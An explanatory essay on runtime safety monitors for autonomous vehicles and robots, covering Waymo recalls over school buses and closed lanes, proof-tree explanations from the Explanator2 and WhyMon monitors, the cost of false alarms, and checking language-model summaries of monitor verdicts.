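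Nobody outside the company can calculate how rare such errors are without the number of freeway trips. But 11 incidents in 40 days, after a recall for nearly the same fault, support the DMV's view that the cause remained. On 19 November, Waymo filed another recall for closed freeway lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles, and was still working on the remedy.

The company filed a second recall on the same day, over how its cars respond to officers directing traffic by hand. It followed a collision described in The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. A Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, but then something briefly blocked its view of the officer. An instruction to stop still applies when the officer is out of sight, so software has to retain the instruction as well as recognise it. Waymo had finished updating its cars on 6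 November, before it filed the recall.

### Staying stopped for a school bus

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and wait until the lights go off. In autumn 2025, Waymo cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for these buses and then drove on too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes this to the combination of an existing rule that a car should not get in the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses, and a new method, released in August, for predicting what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a bus as being in the bus's way, so the car moved off.

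The software had the right category and the car recognised the bus, but one rule overrode another. Neither the rule nor the new predictions had to be wrong on their own. The rule had worked with the old predictions, and nobody had noticed that it depended on them. *ScenicProver* uses contracts for software components, which can expose such a dependence because a new component has to provide every guarantee that the others assume. Someone would still have had to write down what the rule assumed about the predictions.

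Waymo found the first incident, from 22 September, through its own fleet monitoring. Between 5 and 17 November, it updated all 3,067 affected vehicles to prioritize staying stopped for a bus. It knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

On 12 January 2026, an updated Waymo robotaxi met a school bus that was picking up children in Austin, Texas. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, describes the incident in its preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The car stopped and prompted a remote employee in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The employee answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

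In the blackout the answers came too late, and here the answer was wrong. How much a car should rely on an answer depends on what it has already seen. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a car is 90% sure that the signals are active, and that remote staff give the wrong answer 2% of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals are active is

0.9 × 0.02 / (0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.98) ≈ 0.16

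A car that drives on after every such answer would illegally pass a bus about one time in six. It could instead wait until its own cameras show that the stop arms have folded in. Waiting does little harm behind a school bus but much more in the middle of a dark junction, so "stop and ask" can't be the right fallback for both.

In November 2026, the federal regulator opened a recall query, an investigation into whether the update had worked. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). The January incident had a different immediate cause, and the regulator has not yet determined what caused the others, so the incidents don't yet show that the original fault remained after the update.

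Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026. The lack of citations is encouraging, but schools were closed for part of that time. A citation also requires a camera or a police officer to record the violation, so citations give only a lower limit on the number of times the cars illegally passed a bus.

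## Explaining a monitor's alarm to a person

A person who receives an alarm may need to know which assumption failed, which observations show it, what caused the failure and what to do now. For the robot on the wet floor, the failed assumption was that its brakes worked as modelled, and the evidence was that its speed fell too slowly. The cause was water, and the only response left was to keep braking. A monitor can identify the failed assumption and the evidence but not the cause, because worn brakes would produce the same readings. Engineers have to choose the response in advance.

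How much of this a person can use depends on the time available. At a typical reading speed of four words a second, a driver needs 1.5 seconds to read "The car ahead is too close", and at 20 m/s the driver's car travels 30 metres in that time. The driver mainly needs to know what to do. An engineer investigating the incident has days and wants to know the cause and whether the alarm was right. Remote staff are in between, with less time for each car when many cars need help at once.

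### A proof for every verdict

Most monitors report only that a rule holds or fails. Lima, Herasimau and colleagues, in *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric Temporal Logic* (2023), describe a monitor called Explanator2 that also gives the reason, in the form of a proof tree. Metric temporal logic is temporal logic with numerical time limits. It can express the rule that a car brakes within two seconds of every obstacle report:

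obstacle → F[0,2] brake

As before, F means "at some moment". The formula needs no "always", because the monitor evaluates it separately at every event in the log. Suppose the log contains five events:

| Event | Time | Entry in the log |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 s | obstacle |
| 2 | 1 s | brake |
| 3 | 4 s | obstacle |
| 4 | 5 s | steer |
| 5 | 7 s | brake |

The car responds to the first obstacle in time but not to the second. In words, the proof tree for event 3 is:

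- The rule fails at event 3.
  - The log has an obstacle report at event 3.
  - There is no braking within 2 seconds of event 3.
    - The log has no braking at event 3 (4 s).
    - The log has no braking at event 4 (5 s).

Each line follows from the lines indented below it. An "if … then" rule fails when its first part holds and its second part doesn't. "Within 2 seconds" fails when no braking occurs at any event in that period. Lines with nothing indented below them are facts that anyone can look up in the log.

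A separate program checks the tree. It uses the events' times to work out which ones fall within the two seconds, so it would reject a tree that left out event 4. Lima and colleagues used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that this checker is correct, and that a tree for a violation exists exactly when the formula fails. Users who run the checker don't have to trust the monitor, which is about 4,000 lines of unverified code.

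The checker compares the tree only with the log. If the "brake" message at second 5 were missing from the log, the tree would still pass, even though the car had braked in time.

This verdict also comes too late for a driver. The monitor has to read an event from after second 6, here event 5, before it can rule out braking within the two-second limit. Engineers would have to monitor a stricter rule with a shorter limit to warn someone in time.

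### Choosing the smallest explanation

A verdict can have more than one valid tree. At event 2 the rule holds because the log has no obstacle report there, and also because the car is braking. The first reason gives a two-line tree and the second a three-line tree. Explanator2 returns the tree with the fewest steps, because Lima and colleagues expect small trees to be easier to understand.

The choice matters more in one of their abstract examples. We can read it as a rule that requires a car's brake to have stayed on since the radar and the camera both reported an obstacle one to two seconds ago.

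| Event | Time | Brake | Radar report | Camera report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 s | on | yes | yes |
| 2 | 3 s | on | yes | no |
| 3 | 3 s | on | yes | no |
| 4 | 3 s | off | no | no |
| 5 | 3 s | on | no | no |
| 6 | 4 s | on | no | no |

The rule fails at event 6. One tree goes through events 2 to 5 and shows in nine steps that the radar and camera never reported an obstacle together. A smaller tree starts from the fact that the brake was off at event 4, so earlier reports don't count. It only has to show that the radar reported nothing at events 4 and 5, which takes six steps.

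Another six-step tree includes the camera instead of the radar. Both sensors were silent, but the monitor returns only one of these trees. An engineer who read the radar tree might inspect the radar and overlook the camera. An explanation with few steps can therefore leave out part of what went wrong.

The monitor builds the smallest tree for a formula from the smallest trees for its parts, instead of generating every tree and comparing them. For a rule with a time limit, it keeps a list of candidates sorted by size. When a new candidate enters the period that counts, the monitor deletes all larger ones that entered earlier. These would leave the period before the new one does, so they can never become the smallest.

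Lima and colleagues timed Explanator2 on logs of 100,000 events, using random formulas of up to 50 symbols. For formulas about the past, it was about as fast as most of the five monitors they compared it with, none of which explains its verdicts. It was slightly slower when formulas also referred to the future. It used more memory throughout because a tree can contain the whole log.

### Logs with names and numbers

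A real log would distinguish between obstacles, for example by numbering them, and the rule would have to hold for each. Since an obstacle could have any number, the monitor would need infinitely many explanations. *Explainable Online Monitoring of Metric First-Order Temporal Logic* (Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel, 2024) solves this by grouping the values. If the log mentions only obstacles 17 and 23, all other numbers share one explanation, which is that the log has no report of them, so three trees are enough. The method doesn't yet allow rules that compare two unknown values, because two numbers missing from the log might or might not be the same.

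The team tested the new monitor, WhyMon, on a log of about 5 million entries from a Nokia data-collection project. The rule had the same form as the braking rule and required that data deleted from one database be deleted from another within a minute. WhyMon took 17 minutes and 51 seconds, while MonPoly, which only lists the values for which a rule fails, took 1 minute and 10 seconds.

WhyMon took about 0.2 milliseconds per entry on average, but it was much slower with a more complicated rule. Lima, Huerta y Munive and Traytel report in *WHYMON* (2024) that WhyMon needed 48 minutes to process 51 minutes of logins with their rule for detecting stolen accounts by a sudden change of country. At the dataset's average rate, this is about 3,000 logins, or one per second. The graphical interface also had trouble with complex rules on logs of more than 500 entries. Lima and colleagues therefore suggest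 using a fast monitor to find violations and WhyMon to explain short extracts. A car could similarly use a fast monitor to trigger the fallback and a slower one to explain the last few seconds to engineers afterwards.

The explanations also exposed a mistake in the team's rule. The first version counted a user as staying in a country if every login came from there. This is also true of someone who doesn't log in at all, much as the cleaning robot could meet its specification without cleaning. The proof trees showed that the formula was true because there were no logins, and the researchers corrected it. For engineers, this may be the best argument for proof trees, because a bare "holds" or "fails" would have hidden the mistake.

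### Verdicts that have to wait

Francalanza and Cini (2020), in *Computer Says No*, had already described proofs for monitors, using a temporal logic that counts steps instead of seconds. One of their rules is that a traffic light stays green until it turns orange. Their program finds a proof that the rule holds if the log is "green, orange", and a proof that it fails if the log is "green, red". After "green, green" neither proof is possible, so the program keeps the unfinished proof and continues it when the next colour arrives. Later events can't change a verdict the program has already reached.

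Their proofs move through the log one step at a time. A proof that the light didn't turn orange would show that it isn't orange now and that the rule also fails from the next step on, which needs another proof of the same kind. Ten events therefore give ten nested levels, whereas a tree from Explanator2 would have a single level with ten entries. Lima and colleagues think people find the flatter form easier because it matches how they understand the rule, but didn't test this on users.

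Francalanza and Cini's method accepts rules without a deadline, such as "the light eventually turns orange", whereas Explanator2 requires a time limit for anything that has to happen in the future. But Francalanza and Cini's method, the older of the two, can leave a verdict open for longer than necessary. For example, before the first event it can't prove that the light will be either red or not red, although no log could break that rule.

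### Why the car braked late

A proof tree shows why the rule failed, but not why the car took three seconds to brake. The planner may have been slow or the brakes faulty, and the log in the example would look the same in both cases.

A learned decision tree can point towards a cause. The rule "clear sky, after noon" led Torfah and colleagues to the aircraft's shadow. However, such a rule only lists conditions that accompanied failures in the training data, so a person still has to work out how those conditions relate to the failures. The tree could also have listed a condition that merely coincided with them, such as a staff meeting held at the airport on clear afternoons.

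Counterfactual explanations describe what would have changed the outcome. In Temel's *Towards Trustworthy Autonomous Robots* (2026), a simulated warehouse robot stops because a worker is 1.5 metres away. Its log also records that it would have slowed down instead if the distance had been at least 2 metres, and would have continued if the estimated collision risk had been below 0.2. This helps an investigator check whether the robot applied the right thresholds, but it wouldn't reveal an error in the distance estimate, such as 1.5 metres for a worker who was actually 3 metres away.

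Temel reports that 98.1% of 500 simulated decisions could be reconstructed from the log, but also that 23 could not, which would make the figure 95.4%. Either figure mainly reflects the failure rates programmed into the simulation, such as a 2% chance of losing part of the reason. A decision counted as reconstructable if the log contained the action, the alternatives and the reason, so the study doesn't show that an engineer could follow the record. Temel estimates that full records for 100,000 robots over six months would take up over 30 petabytes, and suggests keeping details only for the past day and for decisions the system has flagged.

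For the car, the rule alone gives the counterfactual that braking by second 6 would have been in time, which is true but of little use. To find the cause, engineers would have to replay the incident with one part changed, such as a faster planner, and see whether the car then brakes in time. This requires a model of the car, and the answer is only as reliable as that model.

### What a readable assumption costs

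The weakest assumption that guarantees safety may be too complicated for a person to follow. A simpler assumption with the same guarantee has to exclude more situations, so its monitor raises more false alarms.

Suppose that both cars in the first section's example can brake at up to 8 m/s² and that the follower starts braking half a second after the car ahead. If the follower drives at *v* and the car ahead at *u*, the follower needs a gap of

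*v*/2 + (*v*² − *u*²)/16

At 16 m/s behind a car at the same speed, this is 8 metres. Behind a stationary car it is 24. Engineers who want a simple rule for all speeds up to 16 m/s could require 24 metres everywhere, or distinguish between fast and slow cars ahead. The table shows the effect when both cars drive at 16 m/s, if gaps are spread evenly between 5 and 45 metres:

| Assumption | Alarm below | Share of gaps that cause an alarm |
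|---|---|---|
| the gap is at least as large as the formula requires | 8 m | 7.5% |
| the gap is at least 15 m if the car ahead drives at 12 m/s or more, and at least 24 m otherwise | 15 m | 25% |
| the gap is at least 24 m | 24 m | 47.5% |

All the additional alarms are false, because the follower could stop in time however hard the car ahead braked. One extra condition removes more than half of them. Similarly, each question added to a decision tree can weaken the assumption, but also makes it longer to read.

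Engineers can avoid some of the fixed limit's extra false alarms by having the monitor check the formula but display only "The car ahead is too close". The message is short, and it is true whenever the alarm sounds. But drivers would find the alarm hard to predict. It would stay silent 10 metres behind a car moving at the same speed, then sound 20 metres behind a stopped car. Drivers who don't know the formula might consider such alarms arbitrary, while a fixed limit of 24 metres is easy to learn. An engineer who has time to read the formula has little reason to accept the fixed limit's extra false alarms.

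### Little evidence from people

Seshia's requirement that a person can understand the assumption presumes that people respond better when they know what is wrong. This is plausible, but the work on explainable monitors doesn't test it. Lima and colleagues evaluated their monitors on logs and report no experiment with users. Temel measured what the log contained but didn't ask investigators to use it. The people in Pek's simulator study judged a safety program and weren't responding to explanations.

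None of these studies shows whether naming a failed assumption makes people respond faster, choose a better action or trust the monitor only when they should. Experiments on requests to take over a car can measure how quickly drivers respond, but a driver can respond quickly without understanding the reason for the request. For example, a driver who brakes at every alarm would do well in such a test but would often brake needlessly on a motorway if false alarms were frequent.

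A better experiment would compare an alarm tone, a message that names the failed assumption and a message that names the action to take. It would need to include false alarms to test whether an explanation helps people recognise them. If response times have a standard deviation of 1 second, the experiment would need about 63 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a half-second difference.

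Heyn, Knauss and colleagues (2023), in *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors*, interviewed ten practitioners, most of them from companies that build cars, telecommunications networks or related technology. Five found it difficult to define what a monitor should measure. They were unsure, for example, how a network's confidence relates to whether its output is right. Four could treat the network only as a black box, and one of them said this was because the supplier wouldn't disclose the details. If the engineers who design a monitor don't know what a confidence of 0.7 implies, showing that number to a driver won't help much.

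A person responding to an alarm needs more than information. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that human intervention offers limited protection when operators lack the information, time or authority to act. The Waymo employee who was asked about the school bus gave the wrong answer even though the question was clear. Showing the employee which camera image had led the car to suspect active signals might have helped, but nobody has tested that.

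### Whether acting on the alarm helps

Even a correct, well-explained alarm can prompt a response that does more harm than it prevents. *RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) evaluates monitors by this standard, using two AI models that control a robot arm from camera images and written instructions. In simulation, the researchers could save the state of a run, then return to it and try different responses.

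The data consisted of 1,562 recorded runs, 262 of which failed, and 128,340 simulated continuations. The responses were to carry on, perform a fixed recovery movement or stop and start again. In the recovery movement, the arm paused, put down anything it was holding and drew back before resuming the task.

One of the models failed in 66 of 481 runs on a harder set of tasks. In 14 of these failures, carrying on from some point would still have given the robot at least an even chance of success. Including the recovery movement as a second option raised the number to 34. A situation that is hopeless with one response can therefore be recoverable with another, so an operator would benefit from knowing which responses still work. For the other model, recovery helped no more often than carrying on, and when the researchers deliberately weakened the first model, recovery did worse.

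The study then compared the cost of acting on alarms with the cost of never intervening. Stopping a run that would have failed saves time. Stopping one that would have succeeded wastes a reset and requires another attempt. The highest false-alarm rate at which stopping is still worthwhile is

*f* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × *ds*/*w*

Here *p* is the share of runs that fail, *d* is the share of failures the monitor detects, *s* is the cost saved by stopping a detected failing run early, and *w* is the cost of a false alarm. The researchers set the cost of a reset at 1 and the cost of a typical successful run at 0.1. One monitor, which raised an alarm when the arm had stopped making progress, detected 88% of the first model's failures. With *p* = 0.137, *s* = 0.09 and *w* = 1.24, the limit on its false-alarm rate is 1.0%. Its false-alarm rate was 7.25%, so acting on its alarms raised the cost of each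 completed task.

Even a detector that recognised every failure at the start would reduce costs only if its false-alarm rate were no higher than 2.0 to 3.3%. No monitor was shown to reduce costs in any of 15 comparisons, although 61 of 75 verdicts based on the usual measures of accuracy and timing were in the monitors' favour. With alarm thresholds chosen to minimise cost, five of eight settings produced no alarms in the test runs.

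The result depends heavily on how much harm a failure does. All 262 failures were runs that exceeded the time limit, so they wasted time but caused no damage. Suppose each failure also did damage equivalent to one reset, and every correct alarm prevented it. In the formula, *s* would rise to 1.09 and *w* to 1.40, because the extra attempt after a false alarm could also cause damage. The limit would then be about 11%, and the same monitor would be worth using. For a car that may hit someone, far more false alarms would be acceptable, provided the response to an alarm is safe.

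The response to an alarm also matters. Using the recovery movement instead of a reset cut the additional cost by a factor of 3 to 13, but not by enough to show a benefit on the main tasks. Failures also have to be common enough for a monitor to help. One monitor did reduce the cost under conditions where 34% of runs failed. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues used no human operators, whose time and mistakes would add to the cost of each alarm. But their method could measure the value of an explanation by comparing operators who choose between the responses with an explanation to operators who choose without one.

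### Putting a verdict into words

Few people want to read a proof tree. A language model could turn one into ordinary sentences, but it may add claims that aren't in the tree. For the late braking, it might write, "The car braked late because it didn't detect the obstacle." The log records the late braking but not its cause, and the obstacle report suggests that the sensors had detected the obstacle.

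Ferrando (2025), in *Watchdogs and Oracles*, argues against accepting a language model's output at face value when it supports a monitor. The paper sets out a research programme and contains no experiments. It gives language models tasks such as translating requirements into formulas and predicting likely events, but monitor construction and rule enforcement must remain formal. The system discards any suggestion it can't verify and continues with the ordinary monitor.

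Engineers could apply the same principle to explanations. The safest method uses no language model. Each type of step in a proof tree gets a fixed sentence, and a program fills in the events and times:

"The log has an obstacle report at 4 seconds. It has no braking from 4 to 6 seconds."

This text can contain only what is in the tree, but it is tedious to read when the tree has hundreds of steps. A language model could shorten it, and a second program could translate the shortened text back into formal claims and check that each one is in the tree. If any claim is missing, the person sees the fixed sentences instead. This check would reject the sentence about the car not seeing the obstacle, because no step in the tree is about a cause.

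This check is weaker than the one in *ScenicProver*, where an AI tool wrote proofs and Lean checked them. Unlike a Lean proof, an English sentence can have several meanings, and the program that translates it back may choose the wrong one. If that program is also a language model, it might make the same mistake as the model that wrote the sentence. The engineer should therefore be able to open the tree behind each sentence.

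Checking every claim doesn't prevent omissions. "The log has no braking at 5 seconds" is true, but it leaves out that the car had until second 6 to brake. The program would also have to confirm that the text covers everything the verdict depends on, which limits how much the model can shorten it.

A driver has no time for any of this. Ferrando notes that calls to a language model may take too long for a monitor that has to respond in real time. Before the car goes on the road, engineers can instead write a short message for each assumption, check that it would be true in every case where the alarm sounds, and test it on drivers.
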